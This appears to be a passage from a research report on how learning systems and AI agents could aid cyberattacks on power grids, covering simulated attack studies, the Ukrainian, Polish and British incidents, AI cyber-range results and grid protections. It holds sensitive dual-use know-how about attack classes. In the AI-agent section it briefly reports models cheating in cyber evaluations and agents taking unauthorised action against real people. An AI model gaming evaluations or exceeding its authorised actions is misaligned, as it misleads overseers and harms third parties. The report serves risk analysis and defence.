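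Lakshminarayana, Karachiwala and colleagues reached the same kind of target without learning. They looked for the sequence of false data that would create the largest error in the estimated state of the grid when the control system detects attacks and reacts to them. Given a model of the system, they found this sequence with value iteration, a standard planning method that computes the best action for every situation in advance. They then applied the approach to voltage control in a commercial grid simulator.

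For a defender, a planning method that finds the worst case is arguably more useful than reinforcement learning. A utility has a model of its own grid, so it can use planning to estimate the most that an attack could achieve. A reinforcement-learning agent that fails to find a damaging attack may just not have trained for long enough.

### Manipulated demand

In a load-altering attack, the attacker takes over many internet-connected, high-power devices, such as car chargers and heat pumps, and switches them together to disturb frequency or voltage. Learning does not help with the hard part, which has always been controlling enough devices.

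Learning might help an attacker decide how to manipulate demand. In *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, a report by a task force of the engineering society IEEE, Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) consider attacks that adjust demand in response to the observed frequency especially dangerous on low-inertia grids. Reinforcement learning suits these attacks because they involve continuous feedback and repeated decisions. Mohamed and Kundur's load-switching agents are a small example.

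Much of the research on this class of attack does not use learning, though. *Analysis of Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2022) estimates the effects with rare-event sampling, a statistical technique that concentrates computation on unlikely but severe outcomes. *Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids* (2024) does include a learning attacker, but as an opponent for training protection equipment.

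### Coordinated switching

Finding a damaging order in which to disconnect lines is a search problem, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly with each additional line. The artificial Texas grid has 3,210 lines and transformers, so testing the N-1 rule means checking a few thousand single losses. There are about 5 million possible pairs and, if the order matters, about 33 billion sequences of three.

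*Q-Learning-Based Vulnerability Analysis of Smart Grid Against Sequential Topology Attacks* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2017) uses reinforcement learning to search for sequences of topology attacks on three standard test networks, with a simulation of how failures cascade. The method learned to cause system failures with little effort by the attacker. Yan and colleagues argue that grid operators need to extend contingency analysis to cover deliberate attacks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Smart Grid Protection* (2020) applies learning to a similar search so that defenders know which lines to protect.

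These studies show that learning can find damaging sequences, but whether it finds them better than other methods is much less certain. *A Study of Linear Programming and Reinforcement Learning for One-Shot Game* (2018) applies reinforcement learning and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to networks of 6 and 30 nodes. Reinforcement learning solved the version of the game in which the attacker switches one line, and linear programming solved the version with several lines at once. Because the methods were used on different problems, the study doesn't show which is better. A computer could also test every possible attack on networks this small. The standard 30-node network has 41 lines and transformers, which gives about 64,000 ordered sequences of three.

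Access matters more for this class of attack than for any other, because every step in the sequence requires control of another circuit breaker. Learning would probably let an attacker do the same damage with fewer breakers, but getting control of the breakers is the larger obstacle.

### Solar inverters and batteries

A single rooftop inverter or home battery is too small to matter to a large grid. An attacker would have to control a great many of them, with different makers and owners, and make them act together.

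Zografopoulos and colleagues describe why engineers worry about them anyway. Software determines how an inverter behaves, and an attacker who can reach that software may be able to alter it. Small, slow changes to an inverter's settings can look physically plausible, avoid alarms with fixed thresholds, and gradually make the grid less stable. The researchers also note that each inverter's local controls, if well designed, can weaken an attack before any detector has noticed it.

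The laboratory study of frequency controllers is the most direct evidence on learning in this class. It suggests that an agent can find harmful settings for inverters without a person working them out. It does not show that an agent could coordinate large numbers of inverters in a real network with many owners. Neither of the laboratory's abstracts discusses batteries separately, though batteries also connect to the grid through inverters and can absorb power as well as supply it.

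Little of the wider research fills this gap. Bouslimani, Benbouzid-Si Tayeb and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Security in Smart Grids*, reviewed 100 earlier reviews and found that the literature concentrates on false data injection. Researchers have studied small-scale generation, power electronics and local distribution grids less.

### Where ordinary optimisation does as well

In principle, learning offers no advantage to an attacker who has an accurate model of the grid and enough computing time, because no policy can beat the true optimum. Mohamed and Kundur's agent fell short of the optimal attack, and Lakshminarayana and colleagues could compute the optimal attack for their problem directly. A grid that withstands the best attack a fully informed attacker could make therefore also withstands any learning attacker with the same access and goal.

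Chu and colleagues' simulations come close to such a test for overloaded lines, and the result was reassuring while all equipment was in service. But their optimisation method did not always find the worst attack, so a learning agent might in principle find one that it missed.

Learning should help most when the attacker has no good model of the grid or when there are too many possibilities to work through in advance. It should also help when the grid changes faster than the attacker can recalculate. An outsider attacking a large grid could realistically face these conditions, but most of the studies leave them out because researchers usually test on small networks that they know completely.

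### From a simulator to a live grid

Bouslimani and colleagues list several weaknesses in the simulations used in this research. Most of the simulations are small, and they often omit communication delays. Many also replace the nonlinear equations of a real grid with linear ones, which can lead to solutions that don't work in practice. The review makes these points mainly about defences, but the attackers in these studies operate in the same simulators.

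Robotics researchers have long faced this problem. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) describes how agents that do well in simulation struggle in the real world. Their observations differ from those in training, their available actions were simplified to make the simulator practical, and most simulators assume that actions take effect immediately, whereas real machinery takes time to respond.

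An agent trained in simulation can lose nearly all of its performance on physical equipment. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) tested such an agent on a task unrelated to power grids. On a scale where 1 normally stands for human performance, the agent scored below 0.03 in both real-world set-ups. This was one experiment on a different kind of system, so it doesn't show how large the gap would be for a grid.

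Each of these difficulties also arises in power grids. Readings arrive late or not at all, and lines go in and out of service, so the network may have changed since the agent trained on it. Relays, governors and operators all respond to events on the grid, and an agent trained in a simulator that omits any of them will learn on a grid that reacts differently from the real one. Zografopoulos and colleagues report that attack detectors tested only in idealised models often fail when exposed to real protection logic, measurement noise and delay. Attack agents probably have the same problem.

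The remedy in robotics is often more practice on the real machine. An attacker has very little room to practise on a live grid, because each error is a disturbance that operators, neighbouring utilities or automatic equipment might notice.

There are reasons not to rely on this gap too much. The physics of power flow is better understood than the friction and contact that cause problems for robots, and engineers have been refining grid simulators for decades. Laboratories can also connect real control equipment to a simulated grid (hardware-in-the-loop testing), and Zografopoulos and colleagues say that detectors tested this way carry over to practice far more reliably. A well-funded attacker could test attacks the same way. An attacker may also need to succeed only once, whereas the scores in these studies are averages over many attempts.

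### The classes compared

The researchers assumed the access in every class below, so the table covers only what learning adds once an attacker has it.

| Attack class | What was hard before | What learning changes in the studies | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data against state estimation | Having an accurate, current model of the grid | Replaces part of the model with recorded data, but the false data passes the standard test less reliably | Moderate: several simulations, up to 300 nodes |
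| False data against frequency control | Knowing how the grid responds, and planning around it | Removes the need for a model during the attack, with results somewhat below the known optimum | Limited: simulations of microgrids and inverters |
| False data against voltage control | Having a detailed local model | Reduces the knowledge needed; ordinary planning also works when there is a model | Weak: very few studies |
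| Manipulated demand | Controlling enough devices | May improve the use of devices the attacker already controls | Weak: most impact studies do not involve learning |
| Coordinated switching | Searching a huge number of sequences, and controlling many breakers | Speeds up the search | Moderate that it finds damaging sequences; weak that it beats other methods |
| Solar inverters and batteries | Reaching and coordinating many small devices | Finds harmful settings for inverters | Weak: little on coordination at scale or on batteries |

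## What did attacks on real grids depend on?

Nearly all the studies of learning attackers assume the attacker can already read measurements, change them or switch equipment. Attacks on real grids show how attackers gained that access and what they did with it. Investigators have described three attacks well enough to compare with the simulations: two in Ukraine, in 2015 and 2016, and a coordinated set in Poland at the end of 2025. Much less is public about an attack on a small British power plant in July 2026. This list is almost certainly incomplete, because utilities don't publish everything and an attack can look like an ordinary fault.

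### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power at three regional distribution companies in Ukraine, which deliver electricity from the transmission grid to homes and businesses. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, puts the number of affected customers at about 225,000. Other accounts give about 230,000, with outages of one to six hours. These were the first publicly acknowledged power cuts caused by a cyberattack, according to SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). SANS is a security training organisation, and E-ISAC is the North American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information.

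The attackers reached the control software. They had been inside the companies' networks for more than six months and had obtained real staff logins. On the day of the attack, several people opened circuit breakers remotely, hitting the three companies within 30 minutes of each other. Distribution networks usually feed each customer by one route at a time, so opening the right breaker cuts off everyone beyond it. The attackers did not have to overload a line, feed false data into a calculation or start a cascade.

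Counts of the substations differ. SANS and E-ISAC count at least 27 across the three companies and think the true number is higher. They also cite one company's report that 30 of its substations were disconnected for three hours.

The attackers then erased computers and disabled communications equipment at substations, so the companies could not reclose the breakers from the control centre. The US investigators concluded that the attackers did this to interfere with restoration. The power went off because people used the control systems directly. Malicious software found on the companies' computers helped them gain access and delay the repair. Early press coverage blamed this software for the blackout, but SANS and E-ISAC disagree, because neither of the two programs could have caused it.

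The companies switched to manual operation and restored service within hours. When CISA published its account two months later, they were still running their networks under constraints. The undelivered energy was at most 73 megawatt-hours, about 0.015 percent of Ukraine's daily consumption, or roughly a third of a kilowatt-hour per customer. SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on the power system as low, but they expect the companies would rate it high or critical.

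The US team based its account on interviews with staff at six Ukrainian organisations and could not independently review the technical evidence. Attackers broke into three of the six without affecting their operations. In 2021 the US government attributed the campaign to Russian state actors.

### Kyiv, December 2016

Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, attackers cut off a transmission substation outside Kyiv. Ukrenergo, the national transmission operator, said the city lost about a fifth of the electricity it was using at that hour. Neowin's *New study hints at the potential motives behind the 2016 blackout* reports that the outage lasted just over an hour and that staff ended it by switching the circuit breakers back on.

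This time, a program that analysts call CRASHOVERRIDE or Industroyer opened the breakers. *Anatomy of an attack* (2019) identifies it as the first malicious software to cause the physical effect of a grid attack semi-autonomously. Its developers had built in the switching commands, so nobody had to use the operators' screens to open breakers, as the attackers did in 2015.

Dragos, an industrial security company, later re-examined the attack code and Ukrenergo's network logs and concluded that the hour-long outage was only the first stage. The attackers had also disabled the computer that staff used to monitor the station and had tried to disable some of the station's protective relays. If the relays had been disabled, staff would have restored power to a station that could no longer disconnect its own equipment in a fault. SecurityWeek reported that Joe Slowik, the Dragos researcher who made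 the reassessment, believes the attackers wanted wider outages and a destructive event.

The attack on the relays failed because the messages went to the wrong addresses. Staff may also have restored power sooner than the attackers expected.

The code and logs are good evidence of what the software tried to do, but the attackers' purpose has to be inferred from them, and the likely damage is even harder to estimate. A disabled relay does harm only if current, voltage or frequency then goes outside safe limits, and nobody knows whether that would have happened in Kyiv that night. In April 2022, Ukrainian authorities announced that they had stopped an attack using similar software.

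### Poland, 29 December 2025

The attacks in Poland took place just before New Year, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, describes attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant, and a manufacturer that was only an opportunistic target. CERT Polska compares the attacks to arson because their sole purpose was destruction.

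At the wind and solar farms, the attacker reached the substations that connect each site to the local grid and damaged the equipment that carried measurements out and commands in. The distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the sites kept generating; a wind turbine, for example, can run without instructions from a control centre.

CERT Polska adds that the attacker had enough access to interrupt generation as well. Analyses indicate that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 sites had stopped together. That result depends on how much the sites were producing and what else was running at the time, so it may not hold for more sites or a different day.

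The large plant supplies heat to almost half a million customers. In December, the attacker tried to run a program that would have destroyed the data on the plant's computers. Security software that watches for suspicious behaviour blocked it, and heat supplies continued. The same software had detected a probable attempt to steal logins during a period of suspicious activity between March and July. Investigators could not fully confirm that the same people were behind both the earlier activity and the December attack. But the plant had some warning, and an intruder could still operate inside its network at the end of the year.

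At a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people, the attacker did affect the physical process. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (August 2026) reports that a steam turbine and the system that prepares the plant's process water stopped at about 7:00 a.m., interrupting the joint production of heat and electricity. Staff began recovery at about 7:30 by resetting the affected controllers and reloading their programs from backups, while the attacker remained active in the network until about 10:10. The outage was short, and customers kept both heat and power.

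The quick recovery hampered the investigation because resetting the controllers erased their logs. Contractors were doing maintenance at the plant that day, and the company at first assumed that one of the contractors' engineers had made a mistake. It reported the event for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other incidents, and its analysis took more than three months.

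Investigators disagree about who carried out the attacks. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers behind them overlapped heavily with those of a group that security companies call Static Tundra, Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. Security Affairs' *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland* links this group to Center 16 of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Some security firms, including ESET, instead suspect Sandworm, the Russian group that analysts blame for the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

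CERT Polska found similarities between the destructive program and Sandworm's earlier tools, but considered them too general to establish whether Sandworm took part. Both suspected groups are Russian, so the disagreement matters more for tracking the groups than for judging which country was responsible.

Marcin Dudek, the head of CERT Polska, called the attack "a significant escalation" in an interview that SecurityWeek carried. He said he knew of no other destructive cyberattack on the energy sector in a NATO or EU country. He spoke before the incident in Britain.

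### United Kingdom, July 2026

On 22 August 2026 the Telegraph reported that hackers affiliated with the Iranian regime had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (Stan, 2026) distinguishes the newspaper's account from what the government has confirmed. A government spokesperson acknowledged an incident at "a small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system had never been at risk. Officials would not identify the site.

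The energy minister, Michael Shanks, called the generator "tiny" and said that "there was no threat to the wider grid and nobody lost power", according to Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026). The Financial Times described it as a peaker plant, which runs for short periods when demand is high or supply is tight. Cyber Security News (2026) gives an unofficial figure of roughly 15 MW for its capacity. If that is right, the plant had about 4% of the capacity that disconnected in the Granada area at the start of the 2025 Iberian blackout.

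The attribution to Iran is weaker than many headlines suggest. The government has not publicly blamed anyone, and the claim comes from the Telegraph's sources. The National's *UK energy alert issued after Iranian cyber attack on power plant* (2026) names CyberAv3ngers, a group affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard, as a suspect. Earlier in the year, after the conflict in the Middle East escalated, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen no significant increase in the direct cyber threat from Iran, but it warned that this could change quickly and that Iranian actors almost certainly kept some capability. Iranian involvement is therefore plausible, but there is no public technical evidence for it of the kind CERT Polska published.

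No one has publicly explained what the attackers reached or how the plant came back online. James Griffiths, a former adviser at the intelligence agency GCHQ, says in *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) that four days might be quite a quick recovery, depending on the scale of the attack. Cyber Security News notes that operators may suspend production themselves after a compromise, even one in supporting business systems, until they have checked that restarting is safe. The four-day outage may therefore have been partly a precaution.

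The government briefed energy company executives after the incident. Earlier in August, it and the energy regulator, Ofgem, had confirmed plans for basic cyber resilience requirements for every company Ofgem licenses.

### Direct commands in place of false data

None of the published accounts of the Ukrainian and Polish attacks describes attackers sending false measurements to deceive a state estimator or a controller, or using a system that learned how the grid responded. The British case isn't evidence either way until someone explains how it happened.

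| Case | What the attackers did to the equipment | Stealthy false data | Learning system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine 2015 | People opened breakers through the companies' control systems, then destroyed equipment | None reported | None reported; the people adapted |
| Kyiv 2016 | Software opened breakers with prepared commands; its attempt on the relays failed | None reported | None reported |
| Poland 2025, wind and solar sites | Partly automated destruction of control and communications equipment | None reported | None reported |
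| Poland 2025, large heat plant | Attempted to destroy data, but security software blocked it | None reported | None reported |
| Poland 2025, smaller heat plant | Stopped the controllers that ran a turbine and the water system | None reported | None reported |
| United Kingdom 2026 | Not public | Unknown | Unknown |

The main reason is probably that these attackers didn't need to mislead anyone. False data injection does harm only if software or staff act on the false readings, and Chu and colleagues noted that an attacker who can disconnect lines at will doesn't need it.

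False data has advantages for an attacker who has limited access or wants to stay hidden, for example to profit from distorted electricity prices. The attackers in Ukraine and Poland wanted visible destruction, so these incidents are weak evidence about attackers with other aims.

Destroying a control centre's view of the grid also has a different effect from falsifying it. When screens go dark or equipment stops responding, staff know they have a problem and can send people to operate equipment by hand, as the Ukrainian companies did. Before the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators did not know that their alarms had stopped and kept relying on them. The 2016 Kyiv attack came closest to exploiting such mistaken trust. As Dragos reconstructs it, the plan depended on staff restoring power without knowing that the relays no longer protected the station. The attackers sought to hide the state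 of the equipment, which partly resembles false data injection, although nobody has reported that they falsified readings.

### What the attackers had to know

Attacks on real grids can also be described in terms of access, knowledge, planning and feedback, but in different proportions from the simulated attacks. Access took months in Ukraine. In Poland, the first suspicious activity at the large heat plant came about nine months before the attack, though it may have involved different people. At the smaller plant, the attacker spent about a week exploring the network.

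The attackers mostly needed to know about computers. The three Ukrainian companies managed their networks with three different systems, and the attackers had to learn to operate each one. SANS and E-ISAC are highly confident that the attackers tested their tools beforehand, probably on their own equipment. Unlike training an agent on a simulated grid, this kind of testing shows whether a device will fail, but not how frequency or voltage will respond.

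Two of the known failures came from gaps in this practical knowledge. In Kyiv, messages for the relays went to the wrong addresses. At the smaller Polish plant, the attacker failed to connect to some devices, most likely because of incomplete reconnaissance. A better model of power flow would not have helped with either problem.

In two attacks, the access that let the attackers do harm also let them see what they had done. In Ukraine, they had access to the operators' own control screens. At the smaller Polish plant, the attacker's last recorded action inside the network was to open the plant's monitoring system, which CERT Polska thinks was most likely a check on the results. Reinforcement-learning agents also need feedback on their actions, which researchers supply in the simulations.

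Learning would therefore have removed few of the obstacles these attackers faced. In the simulations, it replaced knowledge of how a grid behaves, and the attackers in Ukraine and Poland needed very little of that knowledge. Someone trying to cause a much larger blackout might need more. On a grid that follows the N-1 rule, spreading an outage further requires either control of many more breakers or a good understanding of which losses would cause a cascade. Search methods like those of Yan and colleagues could help identify those losses.

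The recorded incidents are good evidence about what small and medium attacks require. They are much weaker evidence about attacks on the scale of GovAI's $100 billion damage scenario, which would be about ten thousand times as disruptive as any recorded incident.

### People adapted, and programs followed instructions

SANS and E-ISAC describe the group behind the 2015 attack in Ukraine as "co-adaptive" because it varied its tactics to suit each company's defences and equipment. In security research, an adaptive attacker is one that observes a defence and changes its behaviour in response. In the simulations this attacker is usually software, but in Ukraine it was a team of people with months to prepare.

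Attackers have since automated some of the work. Software opened the breakers in Kyiv, and partly automated actions damaged equipment at the Polish wind and solar sites. At the smaller heat plant, CERT Polska concluded from the timing of the changes to the communications devices that those changes were automated too. An automated program doesn't need to learn anything to act faster than a person and at many sites at once.

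The program used against the Polish wind and solar sites worked through the devices in a fixed order, and when an attempt failed on one device in a network segment, it did not continue to the next. This suggests that whoever wrote it had not planned for failed attempts. A trained agent would have chosen its next action from what it observed.

The evidence that these attacks used AI is narrow. CERT Polska concluded that a large language model had probably written much of the destructive program used at the Polish manufacturer, which overwrote files on office computers. One part of the program contained comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write, and its method of destroying files was slower than a simpler one. CERT Polska's short summary describes this program as identical to the one used at the large heat plant, but the full report treats them as two programs and attributes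 only the manufacturer's to a language model. Using a model to write code before an attack is also very different from using an agent to choose actions during one.

Even so, this use of a language model meant that CERT Polska could not use the program to help identify the attackers, because code of this kind has no distinctive features. Analysts often compare new malicious software with a group's earlier work, and that comparison will become less useful if more attackers use generated code. Evidence from servers and network traffic, which the Polish attribution mainly relied on, would then matter more.

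### What may be missing from the record

Attacks that people notice are more likely to appear in public accounts. The lack of a confirmed case of false data injection is therefore weaker evidence that none has happened than a lack of confirmed destructive attacks would be.

Even a conspicuous attack can easily go unrecognized. At the smaller Polish heat plant, the turbine stopped and the controllers stopped accepting changes, yet the company still had a reasonable innocent explanation. Its report reached people who were looking at dozens of related incidents. Without those other incidents, the contractor might well have been blamed. People can also wrongly suspect hackers after an unexplained failure, as with the frozen readings of January 2019, which came from a broken telecommunications link.

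## How far do AI agents get against industrial control networks?

When a reinforcement-learning agent attacks a simulated grid, researchers have already given it access to the measurements or the switches. Human attackers in Ukraine took months to get that access. Language-model agents can operate computers, so they might do some of that work. Direct evidence of how far they get has been available since early 2026, most of it from tests and a little from real intrusions.

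### The Cooling Tower simulation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds simulated networks called cyber ranges. Each contains computers, services and deliberate weaknesses, and a model has to complete a chain of steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Another, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The model starts inside the network in both ranges.

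No model had finished Cooling Tower, the industrial range, by April 2026, when AISI tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the corporate range, in 3 of 10 attempts, but it failed on Cooling Tower. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing parts of Cooling Tower. The failure therefore revealed little about its skill with operational technology.

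The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate range in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the corporate range in 3 of 10. AISI remarks that capability can jump notably without a new model release.

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete the attack, but they give only a rough idea of how often it succeeds. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent. In July, AISI also reported finding cheating behaviour in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason not to rely on the exact rates.

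### What the simulation leaves out

These ranges have no staff watching for intruders and no defensive software, and a model faces no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. On a real network, monitoring and defensive software can decide the outcome, as security software did at the large Polish heat plant. An agent that tries many things quickly might be easier to notice than a careful person, but a test with no penalty for setting off alarms can't show whether it is.

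Experts also design the ranges to be solvable, arranging the weaknesses into a route that leads to the end. A real network may have no complete route, or one that is hard to tell from dead ends. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI plans to add active defences to future ranges.

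Finishing all seven steps would also fall far short of causing a blackout, because the range represents one industrial system and a large grid can usually lose one site without customers noticing, as happened in Britain in July 2026.

The test may also understate what agents can do. AISI caps each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and it found that performance was still improving at that limit. Developers have also released stronger models since. AISI has tested one of them, GPT-6 Astra, but on a different question, and Cooling Tower appears in no title on its blog since May. The figure of 3 in 10 is best read as one model's performance in spring 2026, and the strongest models at the end of the year would probably do better in the same simulation.

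### How quickly the ability spreads

AISI also gives models shorter, self-contained security tasks and estimates how long a task, measured in human expert time, they can complete with 80 percent success. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. The six longest tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours, and Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt, so the tasks can no longer measure the limits of the best models. The tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs.

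Developers' control over the strongest models lasts only a limited time. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse and ban users, but anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

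If the same gap holds after the announcement of Mythos Preview in April, a comparable open model would appear between August and November 2026. AISI warns against this kind of extrapolation, because open models may not repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. A joint test by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, gives the warning some support. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on the corporate range on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. However, it finished the range once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The two institutes published no result for it on Cooling Tower.

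### Attack plans on paper

Frenos, a cybersecurity company, tested whether AI models can plan attacks on industrial systems (Sabin, 2026, *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*). It gave ten models information about potential targets and asked them to work out the steps towards a set objective. Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 percent of their attempts.

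The other scores were much lower and don't follow an obvious order. Three models that the researchers considered among the most advanced succeeded in 17.9 to 31.9 percent of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model scored 36.2 percent, and the best American open-weight model scored 5.2 percent. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check whether the differences reflect skill, refusals to help or something in the set-up.

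If Frenos divided its plans evenly, each model wrote about 250, so luck explains far less of these scores than of AISI's. But AISI's models had to carry out each step on a working simulated network, while the Frenos models only had to write a plan that the researchers judged successful. Such a plan can still fail when carried out, as the attack on the relays in Kyiv did. Frenos also sells security and has a commercial interest in alarming results, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the test and name the models.

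Harry Thomas, the company's co-founder, thinks the scores, if anything, understate what the models can do. His team used a fairly simple set-up, and he expects the models would have done better with supporting software that gave them more context and feedback. He also argues that AI can map an industrial network patiently and quietly once it is inside. Neither test examined whether the models could avoid detection, because AISI did not penalize them for raising alarms and the other test used plans on paper, which cannot set off alarms.

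### AI-written code against real controllers

In August 2026, five US agencies warned that attackers were already using AI against programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small rugged computers that run machinery such as pumps and turbines. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) describes unnamed attackers who used AI to write scripts, disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools, and looked for poorly protected controllers that were reachable from the internet. Energy is one of the six sectors they targeted most.

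The attackers read data from controllers and wrote to them. The agencies think the attackers were probably studying their targets, testing their tools and preparing to disrupt operations later. The advisory lists equipment damage and safety incidents among the possible consequences. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks.

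The agencies say AI has "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time needed to write working tools of this kind, and that it helps attackers adapt to defences. They have seen the scripts but give no measurements, so this is a judgement. The scripts relied on published information and known weaknesses. The agencies' main advice, which would have been sensible without AI, is that operators should know which controllers they own, update them, take them off the internet, restrict who can change them and watch for unauthorised changes.

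Attackers got further into a water and drainage utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico. The security company Dragos found that they used Claude and GPT models to help plan and conduct a campaign between December 2025 and February 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*. They thoroughly compromised the utility's office systems, then tried to attack its operational technology. People ran this campaign with AI as an assistant, rather than an agent working alone.

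### What gets cheaper, and what may not

These results suggest that AI lowers the cost of the stage that the grid simulations skip. A full attempt at a cyber range with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, two earlier Anthropic models, cost AISI about $85. At advertised prices, the same attempt would have cost an estimated $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On average, these models completed half of the corporate range's steps or fewer, so the prices are for mostly unsuccessful attempts. Still, 20 hours of a human expert's time at $100 an hour would cost $2,000.

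Cheap attempts help an attacker most when failure has no consequences. If a model succeeds 30 percent of the time and each try is independent, five tries give it about an 83 percent chance of at least one success. A utility that notices the first failed try and responds takes away most of this advantage, so detection becomes more valuable as attempts get cheaper.

Lower costs could also affect the limit on very large attacks, which GovAI attributed to the difficulty of coordinating them. Agents that can each work on a target for hours without a person would, in principle, make coordination easier. The published tests set one agent against one small network at a time, so they don't measure coordination on that scale.

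Breaking into an industrial network may not always be the hardest part of an attack. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) discusses a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and the difference was whether the attacker understood the machinery well enough to break it. One attacker with that knowledge destroyed the compressors of an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system.

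This complicates the picture from Ukraine and Poland, where the attackers needed little knowledge of how a grid behaves. Opening a breaker takes less understanding than wrecking a machine. The Frenos scores suggest that language models may also supply some of the missing engineering knowledge, but only to the extent that a written plan can test it. The evidence on how agents handle the physics of a whole grid still comes from reinforcement learning in simulators. Neither line of research has tested a full attack, from a foothold in an office network to a disturbance across a grid.

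### Finding weaknesses in order to repair them

Defenders can use the same abilities, with the advantage that they can examine their own systems openly and with accurate documentation. In Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026), US Energy Department officials say that AI is helping to find vulnerabilities in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another. Modeling these dependencies could matter as much as finding vulnerabilities. The frozen readings that disturbed Europe's frequency in January 2019 began with a failed telecommunications line, a dependency that a list of software flaws would not have revealed.

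The Department of Energy also funds research through a programme called AI-FORTS. One of its three parts is defending energy infrastructure against attackers who use AI, according to the department's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems*. The work involves utilities and national laboratories, including Sandia. Charles Hanley, a senior manager at Sandia, told Sandia Lab News (2026) that the laboratory's grid security work combines threat detection, risk assessment and new AI tools. These descriptions come from the people running the programmes. A count of weaknesses found and then repaired would be stronger evidence that AI is making the grid safer.

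Fixing vulnerabilities is likely to be slower than finding them. The UK government ran a pilot in which frontier models looked for vulnerabilities in departments' public code. Its report *When AI leaves the lab* explains that ranking and reviewing the findings and writing the fixes must fit into human processes without overwhelming them. This is harder for grid operators, because many are short of staff and money, and testing or upgrading equipment can interrupt service.

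Searching for weaknesses on live equipment is risky. Sabin notes that unexpected traffic or commands can disturb industrial systems, so even a failed attack may disrupt operations. A well-meant test could do the same. The agents may also exceed their instructions. During a routine cyber evaluation in 2026, AISI found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A utility that wants an agent to probe its controllers would do better to give it a copy of the system than the live one.

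## Which protections in the grid's equipment and operation hold?

AI agents are making it easier to break into networks, so defenders have to plan for some intrusions succeeding. The harm an intruder can do depends partly on equipment that does not accept network commands. Engineers built most of this equipment to deal with lightning, broken insulation and failing power stations, so it has been used in real disturbances for decades.

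### Why a relay is hard to fool from a distance

If an attacker controls every number that reaches a control centre, operators might see spare capacity on a line that is already full and send more power over it. But the false numbers don't reach the line's protective relay, which takes its readings from instrument transformers in the same substation. If the real current stays above the relay's limit for long enough, the relay disconnects the line.

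Some relays need a communication link because they compare readings from both ends of a line. In newer substations, measurements may also travel over a local computer network instead of separate wires. Engineers usually install backup relays that work from local readings alone.

Load-shedding relays are particularly well placed because each one can detect a shortage of power from the frequency in its own substation, even if an attacker hides the shortage from the control centre. *50 Hertz im Stromnetz* (Schwarz, 2026) describes the largest European example of load shedding. On 4 November 2006 a German operator switched off a 380-kilovolt line, three hours earlier than planned, so that a new cruise ship could pass beneath it. Half an hour later neighbouring lines overloaded and disconnected, and at 22:10 the European grid split into three parts.

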